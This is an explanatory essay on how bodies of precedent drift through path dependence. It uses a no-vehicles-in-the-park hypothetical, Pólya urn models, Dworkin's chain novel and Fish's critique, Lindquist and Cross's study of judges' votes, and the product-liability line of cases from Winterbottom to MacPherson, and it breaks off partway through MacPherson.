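# Path dependence and doctrinal drift in bodies of precedent, from courts to AI case repositories

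## How earlier decisions steer later ones

A precedent is a decided case that serves as a reason for deciding a later one. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, a judge who faces a disputed point of law looks for earlier cases on the same point and usually follows them. Tribunals and arbitrators often do something similar. Some AI developers now keep case repositories, which are collections of examples with recorded judgments that a model or a human labeller consults before judging a new example.

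Many lines of precedent start from a founding text, meaning the statute, policy or written principle that the decisions set out to apply. The text tends to be shorter than the body of cases that applies it. The French law of civil wrongs, for example, rests on five brief articles of the Code civil. A French judgment in this area must cite at least one of them and does not mention earlier cases. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, lawyers regularly cite a vast body of decisions on these articles in argument, and those decisions are in substance part of the law.

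The usual argument for following precedent is that it makes decisions predictable and treats like cases alike. But later decisions also build on earlier ones, so a mistake or an accident in an early case can affect many that follow.

### No vehicles in the park

Suppose a town council bans vehicles from its park. A warden fines a cyclist, who appeals, and the court upholds the fine, reasoning that a pedal-driven machine carrying a rider is a vehicle. That proposition is the holding, the part of the decision that counts as law for later cases. If the judge adds that ponies are also a nuisance, that remark is not binding.

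Stare decisis is the norm that courts stand by earlier holdings. In common-law systems, a later court must follow an earlier decision even if it thinks the decision was wrong, unless it has the power to overrule it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the familiar arguments for this weaker than lawyers tend to assume. Equal treatment, for instance, supports following an earlier case only where the law left more than one acceptable answer, so it gives no reason to repeat a mistake. The better argument for following wrong decisions is that predictable rulings let people plan.

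Next the warden stops a child on a kick scooter. A scooter has no pedals, so the bicycle holding does not cover it and the court is free to allow or ban it. The court reasons by analogy, which means deciding a case the way a similar one was decided. Scooters, like bicycles, carry riders on wheels among people on foot, so the court bans the scooter. It also announces a broader holding that any wheeled device carrying a person is a vehicle.

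Suppose someone then enters the park in a wheelchair. The scooter holding clearly covers this case, but the court can still distinguish the scooter case, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Formally, the new ruling must keep every factor in the old one and still support the old result. A ruling that bans any wheeled device carrying a person who could otherwise walk meets both requirements, because it adds one condition to the existing ones and still covers the child on the scooter.

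A court with the necessary authority could take the more drastic step of overruling the earlier cases, declaring that "vehicle" means motor vehicle and that the earlier courts got the bicycle and the scooter wrong. Courts do this sparingly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Supreme Court wants some special justification, or at least strong grounds, beyond disagreement with the earlier reasoning before it overrules a constitutional precedent. *The Paradox of Precedent About Precedent* (2024) points out that the Court's tests for when to overrule also come from earlier cases.

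The rule a later court draws from an earlier case depends on how abstractly it describes the facts. In one case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. A later court could describe the harmful thing as a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, or anything that can injure if made carelessly. All four descriptions are true, and each yields a different rule. The earlier court's reasoning usually, but not always, supports one level of description over the others.

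Distinguishing is also less visible than overruling. When the court let the wheelchair in, common lawyers would ordinarily think the rule had always allowed for that exception, not that the law changed that day. Any court below the one that made a decision can distinguish it, though only some courts can overrule it. A rule can therefore narrow through many small rulings, none of which the legal system records as a change.

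### Path dependence

A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of its early steps or on accidents along the way, so that present conditions alone cannot explain it. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a standard example. Douglas Puffert, of the University of Warwick, traces the world's most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Stephenson used the same gauge for the new railways, and later lines copied it so that trains could run from one line to another. Over half of the world's routes now use it, although engineers have mostly preferred a broader gauge.

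The order of the park cases matters in the same way. If the wheelchair case had come first, the court might have allowed the wheelchair on the ground that a device moved by muscle power is not a vehicle. The cyclist and the child on the scooter would then have had a precedent in their favor.

In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway separates three kinds of path dependence and finds all of them in common-law courts.

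In increasing-returns path dependence, a concept from economics, each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because continuing is easier than starting again. A judge who adopts an existing analysis saves effort, and people arrange their affairs around that analysis, which makes it harder to abandon. If courts work this way, the earliest cases on a question should have the most influence, and later ones should mostly refine them, even where the early approach was poor.

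The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a serious objection to accounts of this sort. They argued that people who can foresee a bad outcome and coordinate have a strong incentive to avoid it, so an inferior path should rarely last unless the burden of leaving it outweighs the benefit. Puffert replies that foresight was poor in most of the interesting cases. Judges also seem to have poor foresight. *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law* (Sourgens 2016) quotes Hathaway's observation that even judges who try to establish a rule for future cases cannot predict or control how later courts will use it.

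Evolutionary path dependence, an idea from biology, predicts that a doctrine will barely move for long periods and then change a great deal in short bursts. Between bursts, the law lags behind the society it governs. Hathaway expects the lag to be worst in constitutional law, where the bursts are fewer.

Sequencing path dependence comes from rational choice theory and requires at least three deciders and three options. Suppose three judges must decide whether "vehicle" means motor vehicles only, anything a person rides, or anything on wheels. Judge A ranks the readings motor, ridden, wheels. Judge B ranks them ridden, wheels, motor, and Judge C ranks them wheels, motor, ridden. By two votes to one, the court prefers motor to ridden, ridden to wheels, and wheels to motor, so each reading loses to another. If the first case is a choice between motor and ridden, motor wins, then loses to wheels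 in a later case. If the first choice is between ridden and wheels, ridden wins, then loses to motor. As long as stare decisis stops the court from reopening the first comparison, the order of the cases determines which reading becomes law.

Path dependence implies that whoever controls the order of cases has power over the result, and litigants know it. Hathaway gives the example of the campaign by the NAACP, the American civil-rights organisation, that led up to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in public schools. Sourgens considers this a virtue, because if order had no effect, the people a legal system governs could not influence it through the cases they bring. Hathaway is less comfortable with it, and suggests that courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful.

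Scholars disagree about how tightly earlier decisions bind real courts. Vermeule, reviewing Michael Gerhardt's *The Power of Precedent*, reports Gerhardt's view that precedent has limited force in hard cases at the US Supreme Court. Bell (2013) argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for change depends on how embedded a rule is, meaning how many other parts of the law rest on it. A park rule about scooters, for example, is much easier to abandon than the definition of a contract.

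### An urn with two colours

The Pólya urn is a model that isolates the effect of increasing returns. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, a person draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. A red ball might stand for a decision to read a rule broadly, and a blue ball for a decision to read it narrowly. Each step then represents a new court picking an old case at random and copying it.

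The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of red rises to 2/3. After another red, it is 3/4. Early draws change the share of red balls the most. The first moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%, but once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the share settles.

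But the proportion of reds could have settled anywhere. Four draws can produce three reds and one blue in four different orders. If the blue comes last, the probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is 1/20. If it comes first, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. All four orders are equally likely, so the chance of three reds is 4/20, or 1/5. The same calculation gives 1/5 for zero, one, two and four reds. In general, after *n* draws every possible number of reds from 0 to *n* has probability 1/(*n* + 1). After many draws, the urn is as likely to be close to 20% red as close to 50% or 80%, and anyone who looks at it then will see a stable proportion that the starting conditions did not determine.

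The political scientist Scott Page, in *Path Dependence* (2006), declines to call the urn path-dependent because the next draw depends only on how many balls of each colour have come out, not on their order. The broader usage, which counts accidents as well as order, suits courts better because either the accidents or the order of cases can decide what the law becomes.

Page also describes two variants. In one, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, and the share always returns to one half, however lopsided the start. In the other, draws of one colour add far more balls than draws of the other, and the favoured colour takes over the urn whatever happens early on. In both variants, past draws affect the next one but not where the process ends. So even when a court habitually consults old cases, whether history fixes the law in the long run depends on what each new decision adds to the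 stock of precedent.

Courts differ from urns because judges read reasons and can overrule earlier decisions. Page describes stare decisis as biasing later decisions toward early ones without determining them.

### Drift, and what it is not

Doctrinal drift is the cumulative movement of the applied rule away from the founding text, or from the first rule the courts announced, without any single decision to replace it. Suppose that after the scooter the courts ban roller skates, because they too put a person on wheels, then a toddler's ride-on toy, then a pram. Each ruling is a modest step from the one before, though nobody set out to make a rule against vehicles keep out prams. Gillette (2000), in *The Path Dependence of the Law*, discusses a similar worry held by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, that courts misunderstand an old rule and then give it a broader scope than it had when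 it made sense. Gillette adds that this may go unnoticed because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has less need to justify the result, and so less occasion to discover that conditions have changed.

Drift and path dependence often occur together, but either can occur alone. The law on innocent buyers of stolen goods is an example of path dependence without drift. Some legal systems let the buyer keep the goods and others return them to the original owner, and arguably buyer and owner have equally good claims. Whichever answer the first court gives, later courts can repeat it for a century without changing the rule. Page's lopsided urn illustrates drift without path dependence. If every judge leans toward wider bans, the park rule will widen whichever device comes up first, and the order of cases will affect only the intermediate rulings.

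*The Binding Force of Law*, by Sigstad and Spamann, models a legal rule as a set of weights on the facts of a case plus a threshold for liability. The law at any moment is the set of all such rules that fit past holdings. Each new case eliminates the rules that would have decided it differently, so unless a court overrules something, the range of open questions can only shrink or stay the same. Judges still choose the outcome they prefer whenever some surviving rule allows it, so doctrine drifts even though every decision is lawful, and the direction depends on which cases arrive and in what order. Because lawful decisions only remove rules from the original set, the drift in the model stays within what the law permitted at the start. A ban on prams under a rule about vehicles arguably goes beyond what the rule permitted, and explaining it requires some other mechanism, such as a chain of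 analogies in which courts compare each case with the last one and stop checking the text.

Drift differs from open amendment. If the council rewrites its notice to read "no vehicles except bicycles", it changes the rule with authority and on a known date, and it can answer for the change. A court that overrules a precedent also changes the rule openly. Applying an unchanged rule to new facts is not drift either. An electric scooter that did not exist when the court decided the kick-scooter case is still a wheeled device carrying a person, so banning it adds to the list of banned objects without changing the rule.

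Davies, in *How the Court's path dependence affects its role as a relational actor* (2023), sorts changes in the case law of the European Court of Justice into technical adjustments, clarifications, progressive steps that expand EU law, and restrictive overrulings that cut it back. He acknowledges that many judgments would fit more than one category. Restrictive overrulings are almost absent, far rarer than at the US Supreme Court. If a court hardly ever cuts the law back, even occasional expansions will add up.

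Any claim of drift also needs a fixed point to measure from, and there are at least three candidates: the wording of the founding text, the purpose of the people who wrote it, and the first decisions that applied it. These can give different results. Few people would call roller skates a vehicle, so a ban on them is drift from the wording. If the council wanted to protect walkers from collisions, the ban serves that purpose rather well. The rule has moved some distance from the bicycle case, which dealt with pedal-driven machines. The wheelchair exception strains the wording, because a wheelchair is a conveyance on any ordinary understanding, but it fits the purpose.

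Current doctrine cannot be used to measure how far a line of cases has drifted, because the doctrine shifts with the cases. Lawyers call a decision wrong when it goes against the reasons that existing law recognises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who sue for the cost of raising a healthy child after a negligent sterilisation. Some legal systems allow the claim and others refuse it, and both may be right within their own doctrine. By the same reasoning, a ruling that would have been an error in the first year of a line of cases may be correct in the thirtieth, because the cases in between have changed what counts as correct.

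Lawyers have long hoped that a growing body of cases will keep the interpretation of a text stable. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared judges to novelists writing a chain novel, each bound a little more tightly by the chapters already written. The models above allow accumulating cases either to stabilise interpretation or to move it away from the text, which raises the question of when each happens.

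## Dworkin's chain novel and a test of it on judges' votes

Ronald Dworkin developed the image of the chain novel in several essays of the early 1980s, including *Natural Law Revisited* (Dworkin, 1982), and returned to it in his book *Law's Empire* (1986). In the 1982 essay, a group of novelists draw lots. The one who draws the lowest number writes an opening chapter and sends it to the next writer, who adds a chapter and passes both on. Each is told to make the book the best novel it can be, and a single novel rather than a set of short stories whose characters share names. So every writer after the first must decide what the existing chapters are about before adding to them.

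Dworkin imagines a writer who receives the opening of Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* and has to continue it. Scrooge might be wicked by nature, or he might be a decent man corrupted by a greedy society. If the account of Scrooge's early life contradicts one of these readings, the writer must use the other. If both fit the text, the writer picks whichever makes the better book, which will probably depend on whether they think real misers are greedy by nature or become so through their circumstances.

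Dworkin thought judges were in much the same position. They read what earlier judges did, form an opinion about what those judges were collectively doing, and carry it on. In a 1982 essay for Critical Inquiry, he argued that a statement of law is an interpretation of legal history, which requires both description and evaluation. He was rejecting the simpler views that such a statement just reports past events, such as a legislature's vote, or that it expresses what the speaker would like the law to be.

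### Fit and justification

A reading of the past cases must both fit and justify them. It fits them if it accounts for what earlier courts decided without dismissing too many of their decisions as errors. It justifies them if it shows that they serve a sound political ideal. Two judges who agree completely about fit can still disagree about justification, because they have different ideas of justice.

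Dworkin imagines a judge deciding a case in which a careless driver hits someone while a relative watches, and the relative sues for the emotional harm. One reading of the earlier accident cases makes drivers liable for any harm they could have foreseen. Another limits the claim to people who were themselves in physical danger. The judge finds that both readings fit the cases reasonably well, so he stops comparing them on fit and chooses foreseeability because it better respects the rights that injured people ought to have.

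Fit is supposed to stop judges from reading whatever they like into the past. Dworkin points out that nobody can treat an Agatha Christie thriller as a philosophical novel about death, because too much of the plot would then have no purpose. Similarly, a judge who favours strong consumer rights could not find them in a long, unbroken run of decisions for the makers of defective products, and would have to concede that the law went the other way.

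The two tests are less separate than this suggests. Dworkin recommends a rough threshold of fit as a working method, but warns against treating it as a fixed line. A judge may accept a reading that fits less well if it is far more just than its rivals. In practice, a judge who feels more strongly about the right answer needs less support from earlier cases.

### A novel that wanders

Every chapter of a novel can pass both tests even when the last has almost nothing to do with the first. Suppose six people write one. The first introduces Marta, a lighthouse keeper who logs every passing ship because she wants to find out which one left her brother to drown. In the second chapter, an insurance clerk named Ivo comes to the island to copy the log for a disputed claim, and the two quarrel over a missing page. The third writer decides the book is about who controls records and follows Ivo back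 to the city, where he discovers that his employer has been altering ships' logs for years. Ivo exposes the fraud and becomes famous in the fourth chapter, and he runs for mayor in the fifth. The sixth chapter is a comedy about a vain mayor who wants a statue of himself in the harbour.

No chapter contradicts an earlier one, and each writer had a theory of the whole book. The sixth writer took it to be the story of an honest man spoiled by success. Chapters two to five support that reading quite well, and under it Marta's chapter becomes a slow opening that explains where Ivo found his first clue. Each writer also followed the liveliest thread available, so it is hard to say that any of them made the book worse.

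Part of the trouble is that the record keeps growing. Suppose each writer will accept a reading that leaves up to one chapter in five unexplained. The second writer has only Marta's chapter and must respect it. The third, fourth and fifth writers must respect it too, because they have only two, three and four chapters, and leaving out even one would exceed the limit. The sixth has five chapters and can leave Marta's out. If the book reached fifty chapters, the next writer could ignore the first ten. Dworkin gives no such figure and would probably object to one, but any tolerance for error that grows with the record lets later writers disregard the opening.

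A statute is more secure than an opening chapter in one way, since a court cannot dismiss it as a mistake. But a court can dismiss the early decisions that read the statute closely.

Dworkin would say that the sixth writer read the earlier chapters badly. *Law's Empire* uses "integrity" for the judge's duty to treat the law as a coherent whole, including its beginning. A novel whose later chapters ignore why its first character was keeping a log is flawed, however good the comedy. The sixth writer could also have treated some earlier chapters as mistakes, dropped the campaign for mayor, and sent Ivo back to the island with the missing page. In the same way, a court that notices it has banned prams under a rule about vehicles could decide that the rulings on roller skates and ride-on toys were wrong, and go back to the council's words.

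This answer is good but incomplete, because a judge can call either the early or the late decisions mistakes. Discarding the late cases returns the law to the text, while discarding the early ones completes the departure from it. Dworkin's list of questions that any judge's approach to fit must settle includes how many decisions a reading may set aside and whether agreement with later decisions should count for more than agreement with earlier ones, but he leaves both open. A judge who gives more weight to the later cases will regard the early ones as anomalies and will still be following the method correctly.

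Dworkin also admits that no real judge can survey the whole record, so he invented Hercules, a judge with superhuman powers, to do it. Ordinary judges try to justify the parts of the law that seem immediately relevant, though they should be ready to look further. If those parts are mostly the latest cases, judges may never check their decisions against the earliest ones.

In *A Re-Examination of Ronald Dworkin's Relationship to Originalism*, Fortson attributes to Dworkin a modified originalism tied to legal principles. Originalism is the view that a legal text keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. If Fortson is right, a Dworkinian judge always has a reason to return to the principles behind the founding text, however many cases have accumulated since.

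Critics have doubted that integrity rules out very much. Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) uses the example of the television series *Dallas*, whose producers killed off Bobby Ewing when the actor quit. Ratings fell, the actor wanted to come back, and in the next season the producers explained the death as a dream Bobby's wife had had. Millions of viewers thought this fitted the story well enough. If a writer can undo a central event that way and still claim to be continuing the same story, the duty to continue it constrains the writer little. The philosopher Brian Leiter suggests that Dworkin can answer this by saying that some past practices were never law at all, but Legal Planet considers that answer circular.

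### Fish's objection

The literary theorist Stanley Fish attacked a different part of the image, the idea that each novelist has less freedom than the one before. In Levinson's (1984) summary, Fish thought the first writer's freedom and the last writer's constraint were equally illusory. The first writer already works within shared ideas of what a novel is. The last must interpret the twelve earlier chapters to find out what respecting them requires. Nobody can predict from the chapters alone which interpretation a conscientious writer will reach, so the thirteenth chapter could go somewhere that none of the earlier writers expected.

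If Fish is right, fit cannot be an independent check. A writer who decides that the lighthouse novel is a satire on ambition will also find satire in the early chapters, so the new chapter will fit them. Similarly, the park court must decide what the scooter case was about before it can ask whether a ban on prams fits it.

Dworkin replied that he had never claimed interpretation was objective in the sense Fish had in mind, and he called the issue of objectivity a kind of fake. He was describing what readers do all the time, which is to distinguish interpreting a text from making something up and to think some interpretations are better than others. Dworkin said Fish could not account for either distinction.

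The reply seems fair, but it does not show that constraint grows. Fish thought judges were constrained by the practice of judging, which all of them have learned and which therefore bound the first judge on a question as much as the fiftieth. One can accept Dworkin's distinction between interpretation and invention and still doubt that the fiftieth judge has less room to interpret. Barzun (2023), in *Clash of the Titans*, concludes that neither man satisfactorily answered the real question between them, which was whether ideas help explain judges' decisions and how law changes over time.

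### Measuring constraint

*Empirically Testing Dworkin's Chain Novel Theory* (Lindquist and Cross, 2005) turns part of this dispute into predictions about judges' votes. If Dworkin is right, judges should have less discretion as precedents on a question accumulate, and if Fish is right, there should be no trend. The legal realists, who doubt that legal rules explain much of what judges do, offer a third prediction, that discretion should grow. On their view, courts make exceptions to rules and then exceptions to the exceptions, so a judge with a large stock of cases can find support for almost any result.

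Earlier studies had mostly measured the force of precedent at a single moment, and their results varied with the court. Harold Spaeth and Jeffrey Segal followed US Supreme Court justices who had dissented from a landmark decision and found that they deferred to it in later cases only 11.9% of the time. Dan Pinello, who studied gay-rights cases in state and federal courts, found that a favourable precedent directly on point had a strong effect and an unfavourable one a much weaker effect, and that both mattered less in the highest courts.

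Lindquist and Cross tested the chain novel idea on the US Courts of Appeals, the federal courts just below the Supreme Court. These courts cannot pick their cases, and a three-judge panel generally cannot overrule another panel of the same court, so precedent ought to constrain their judges fairly strongly.

Nobody can directly observe precedent constraining a judge, so Lindquist and Cross looked for signs that judges were free to choose. Judges tend to vote in line with their politics, so liberal and conservative judges should vote alike when precedent leaves them no choice, and differ more as it leaves them more choice. Lindquist and Cross classed each vote as liberal or conservative, counting a vote for a union against a business, for example, as liberal. They placed each judge on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, mostly using lawyers' descriptions in a directory of federal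 judges.

This method measures how much room judges have for their own politics, not how far the law has moved from its text. If every judge on a court followed a line of cases that had drifted far from the statute, their politics would not affect their votes, and precedent would appear to constrain them perfectly. Judges might also split along political lines over two readings that are equally faithful to the text.

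### Votes without precedent

A case of first impression raises a legal question that no earlier decision settles. Lindquist and Cross found 284 such cases from 1984 to 1988 in four circuits, the regional divisions of the Courts of Appeals. In each case, an opinion said the question was new. They compared these cases with 600 others drawn at random from the same courts and years. They had 2,097 votes after leaving out visiting judges.

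They then estimated how much each step toward the conservative end of the scale raised the odds of a conservative vote. They controlled for other influences, such as whether the court was in the South, the kind of litigant on each side, which side was defending the lower court's result, and whether outside groups had filed briefs.

The coefficient on ideology was 0.121 in ordinary cases and 0.274 in cases of first impression, a difference of 0.153 (the interaction term). These coefficients are changes in the log odds, which are hard to interpret on their own. If a judge at the middle of the scale is equally likely to vote either way, the most conservative judges would vote conservatively about 56% of the time in a case with precedent and 63% in a case of first impression. The most liberal judges would do so about 44% and 37% of the time.

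The contrast was much larger in the 393 votes on civil rights and civil liberties. The coefficient in ordinary cases was 0.141, too small to distinguish reliably from zero, and the interaction term was 0.796. By the same conversion, the most conservative and most liberal judges would be at 57% and 43% with precedent, and at 87% and 13% without it. In criminal cases the interaction term was not statistically significant. But ideology did not significantly affect votes in ordinary criminal cases either, and more than 77% of all criminal votes favored the government, so these cases offered little chance of detecting a constraint on ideology.

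Lindquist and Cross think judges are unlikely to call a question new just so they can decide it more freely. Such claims are rare, other judges and lawyers would notice a false one, and dissenting judges in their sample hardly ever disputed that a question was new.

A harder problem is that new questions may differ from ordinary appeals in more than their lack of precedent. A random sample of appeals includes many routine cases that any judge would decide the same way, because the facts or the statute leave little to argue about. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the difficulty of the cases. Even so, the result counts against the view that precedent has no influence on judges' votes. The gap is widest in civil rights, where judges probably care most about the outcome, and ideology had no clear effect there when judges had precedents to follow.

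### Thirty years of "under color of"

The other half of the study follows one phrase through time. Section 1983, a federal statute from 1871, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights "under color of" state law. Courts cited it in only nineteen decisions during its first 65 years. Then in 1961 the Supreme Court held in *Monroe v. Pape* that people can act under color of state law even when the state has forbidden what they did, and lawsuits multiplied. Most disputes over the phrase concerned who counts as the state, such as whether a private hospital does if it takes public money, or whether a creditor does if they get a sheriff to seize someone's goods.

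The statute suits this test because its words are broad and Congress left them almost untouched during the period, apart from a 1979 amendment that extended them to the District of Columbia. The study does not cover the doctrine of official immunity, which courts also built on the statute. If Dworkin is right, three decades of decisions on one short phrase should have left judges with less to disagree about.

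Lindquist and Cross identified more than 700 appeals-court decisions on the phrase after *Monroe* and analysed 350 of them, from seven circuits, with 939 votes between 1961 and 1990. They classed each vote by how the judge answered the "under color of" question, since a plaintiff could win on that point and still lose the case. Over the whole period the coefficient on ideology was 0.215, so the judges clearly disagreed to some extent along political lines. Lindquist and Cross then split the votes into three roughly equal groups.

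| Years | Votes | Ideology coefficient | Coefficient after controlling for type of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1975 | 322 | 0.162 | 0.143 |
| 1976–1982 | 298 | 0.240 | 0.290 |
| 1983–1990 | 319 | 0.436 | 0.417 |

The judges' votes moved apart as precedents accumulated. In the same evenly balanced case as before, the most conservative and most liberal judges would be at 58% and 42% in the first period, and at 71% and 29% in the last.

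Lindquist and Cross suggest that the force of precedent rises and then falls as decisions accumulate. At first judges have little to guide them and rely on their politics. Then a few clear decisions constrain them. Later there are so many decisions that judges can choose among them, and politics again influences their choices. As evidence for the middle stage, they report that ideology had no statistically significant effect when they analysed the second period alone. But the estimated effect of ideology was larger in that period than in the first, though less precise. The figures are consistent with precedent constraining judges to about the same degree until the early 1980s, and they provide no real evidence that the constraint grew stronger.

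The evidence for a rise in the last period is also weaker than it looks. The coefficient was 0.274 higher than in the first period, with a standard error of 0.161. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eleven. Lindquist and Cross mark the result as significant, which seems to require a one-sided test for an increase, although the theory they were testing predicted a decrease. The study is stronger evidence against Dworkin than for the realists. Steadily tightening constraints should have pushed the coefficient toward zero, but by the 1980s it was well above zero.

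### Whether the late cases were harder

A rival explanation is that people stop litigating the easy questions once courts have settled them, so the cases that still reach an appeals court are the doubtful ones. Judges would then disagree more in later years even if each precedent bound them as tightly as ever. Dworkin could accept the study's numbers and still say that more of the law had become settled, because the study looked only at cases where the law was still in doubt.

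To check this, Lindquist and Cross identified five recurring kinds of case: claims against attorneys, private schools and colleges, private health-care providers, creditors, and off-duty police officers. These made up about 50% of the cases in the first period, 42% in the second and 41% in the third, so the mix did shift toward less familiar disputes. They then repeated the analysis with a separate control for each kind. The increase in the ideology coefficient between the first and last periods was again 0.274, with a slightly larger standard error of 0.168.

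This shows that the change in the mix of these five types does not explain the result, but it is much weaker evidence against a change within each type. Hospital claims may well have been closer cases in 1988 than in 1965, because lawyers had learned which ones were hopeless. One of the study's findings supports this possibility. Plaintiffs without lawyers, who brought about 15% of the cases, lost more often than others over the thirty years, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the type of case. Lindquist and Cross infer that these plaintiffs were raising issues that courts had already decided against people like them. Plaintiffs with lawyers presumably dropped many such claims, which therefore never entered the data.

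The same doubt applies to another piece of evidence. In the first period, defendants who were attorneys or creditors did markedly better than other defendants. By the third period, that advantage had disappeared. Lindquist and Cross take this as a sign that consistent precedents failed to constrain later courts. But if repeated defeats discourage all but the strongest claims, plaintiffs will start to win more often even though courts are applying the same rule.

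An even simpler explanation for the creditor cases may be that appeals courts were following Supreme Court precedent when they ruled against creditors after 1982. That year, in *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil*, the Supreme Court held that a supplier had acted under color of state law by using a state procedure to have a sheriff attach a debtor's property. The study controls for the Supreme Court's general political leaning in each year, but not for individual decisions like this one.

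Lindquist and Cross caution that the judges appointed by Presidents Carter and Reagan may have been further apart politically than earlier judges, which would increase the effect of ideology in the 1980s regardless of precedent. They answer that, under Dworkin's theory, even strongly motivated judges should be influenced by twenty years of earlier decisions. They also accept that civil rights is an unusually political field and that Dworkin's theory might fit a less political one better. Research on other areas of law does not settle the matter. A study of death-penalty decisions also found that ideology grew in importance over time, but Paul Wahlbeck found that the Supreme Court was less likely to change the law on searches and seizures where it already had a base of precedent.

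Lindquist and Cross conclude that path dependence in American law is fairly weak, and that people who fear it will lock in bad decisions can worry less. Votes can't support a conclusion that broad, because judges who disagree about the outcome may still be applying a test they inherited from earlier cases. Mark Richards and Herbert Kritzer, whose work on free-speech cases Lindquist and Cross discuss, found that landmark Supreme Court decisions affected later ones by establishing which facts mattered. Something similar happened with Section 1983. By 1982 the Supreme Court had told lower courts to look for a close enough link between the state and the conduct at issue, for a public function in private hands, or for joint action with officials. A liberal and a conservative judge could vote in opposite directions on whether a hospital's link to the state was close enough, and Lindquist and Cross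 would count those votes as evidence that precedent had left the judges free. Yet both judges would be applying a test that courts devised and that the 1871 statute does not contain.

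## Dangerous products, 1842 to 1916: how analogies replaced a rule

The judges in Lindquist and Cross's study applied a test they had inherited from earlier courts. Such tests can change too, sometimes while their wording stays nearly the same. The standard American example is a series of cases about whether people can sue over a defective product that someone else bought. In 1842 an English court held that an injured coachman could not. By 1916 New York's highest court allowed such claims against the manufacturer of anything likely to endanger life if badly made.

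Edward Levi, a law professor who later became US Attorney General, used this series of cases in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) to explain how judges reason from one case to the next. Writers have retold it so often that Hunt, in *Reason and Precedent in the Law*, apologises for telling it again. The judges had no statute to interpret, so the first rule is the natural baseline for measuring drift.

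### The coachman and the mislabelled poison

Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. Other contractors provided the horses and hired Winterbottom to drive. In August 1840 the coach broke down on the way to Holyhead, and Winterbottom fell and was lamed for life. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the Court of Exchequer held that he could not sue Wright because the two men had no contract with each other. Lawyers call this requirement privity of contract.

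In the nearest precedent, a father had bought a gun for his son to use, the seller had lied about its condition, and the son recovered damages for his injuries. Wright's lawyer said that case was different, and warned that if Winterbottom's claim succeeded, every victim of a recent accident on the Versailles railway could sue the maker of the broken axle. Winterbottom's lawyer answered that a badly built coach was dangerous too and that a coachman was bound to drive it, and compared Winterbottom to a soldier whose army musket bursts. The judges distinguished the gun case because the seller had committed fraud. Baron Alderson thought the only safe rule was to let nobody sue except the parties to the contract, because if the court went one step further, "there is no reason why we should not go fifty."

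New York took the first step away from the English rule ten years later, in *Thomas v Winchester* (1852). Winchester, a dealer in medicinal extracts, sold a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, labelled as dandelion. It passed through two druggists to Mary Ann Thomas, who became dangerously ill. Judge Ruggles accepted the English rule, under which someone who builds a bad wagon or shoes a horse badly owes nothing to a stranger who later hires it. But he held that selling poison under a false label put human life in "imminent danger", and compared it to handing a child a loaded gun. The first buyer was a dealer who would never take the drug himself, so the danger fell almost entirely on people who had no contract with Winchester. The exception now covered mislabelled poison and similarly dangerous acts.

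### A wheel, a boiler, a scaffold and an urn

In *Thomas* the danger lay in an act, the sale under a false label. In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870) the court asked whether the object itself was dangerous. A manufacturer had sold an iron balance wheel for a circular saw after pointing out its flaws to the buyer. Five years later a neighbour was using the wheel when it flew apart and killed him. The people suing on his behalf compared the wheel to the poison in *Thomas*. The court compared it to carriage wheels, wagon axles and chairs, which can hurt people when they break but are not dangerous by nature. It said that poison, gunpowder, spring guns and loaded rifles are dangerous by nature and are generally intended to do harm.

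The next case, *Losee v. Clute* (1873), involved a steam boiler at a paper company. According to the evidence, its makers had used poor iron and knew that it would stand near houses and shops. It exploded after about three months and damaged a neighbour's property. Lott compared the makers to a builder who has finished a job and handed it over. He dealt with the poison case in one sentence, saying that *Loop* clearly showed it did not apply. Yet the court in *Loop* had pointed to five years of safe use and to a buyer who knew about the flaws, and the boiler case had neither. A boiler that can wreck a neighbourhood is arguably more like poison than like a chair, but Lott relied on the comparison in *Loop* and never made that one himself.

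The category then began to widen with *Devlin v. Smith* (1882). A builder named Stevenson put up a ninety-foot scaffold for a painter's men to work inside a courthouse dome. He nailed a joint that witnesses said should have been lashed with rope. It broke, and one of the men died. Rapallo repeated the general rule and the wagon example, then said it was hard to imagine a clearer case of imminent danger. He drew support from an earlier decision about a scaffold more than fifty feet high. The defendant in that case had also owned the premises, but Rapallo thought the claim could have succeeded without that fact. The exception now covered an object that, like the balance wheel and the boiler, is safe when well made.

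In 1908 the court let a jury consider a claim over a bursting bottle of aerated water. The next dispute concerned a steam-heated coffee urn that exploded almost the first time it was used, scalding a hotel company's president and killing another person. The New York Appellate Division (1908) said that a steam boiler came very near belonging on the list with poison and gunpowder, although *Losee* had left one off thirty-five years earlier. On further appeal, Hiscock (1909), in *Statler v. George A. Ray Manufacturing Co*, thought earlier cases had settled that strangers could sue over such an appliance. By then "inherently dangerous" covered a coffee urn if bad construction could cause its steam and pressure to injure people nearby.

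### MacPherson's wheel

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, the car collapsed, and he fell out and was hurt. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it, although a reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect.

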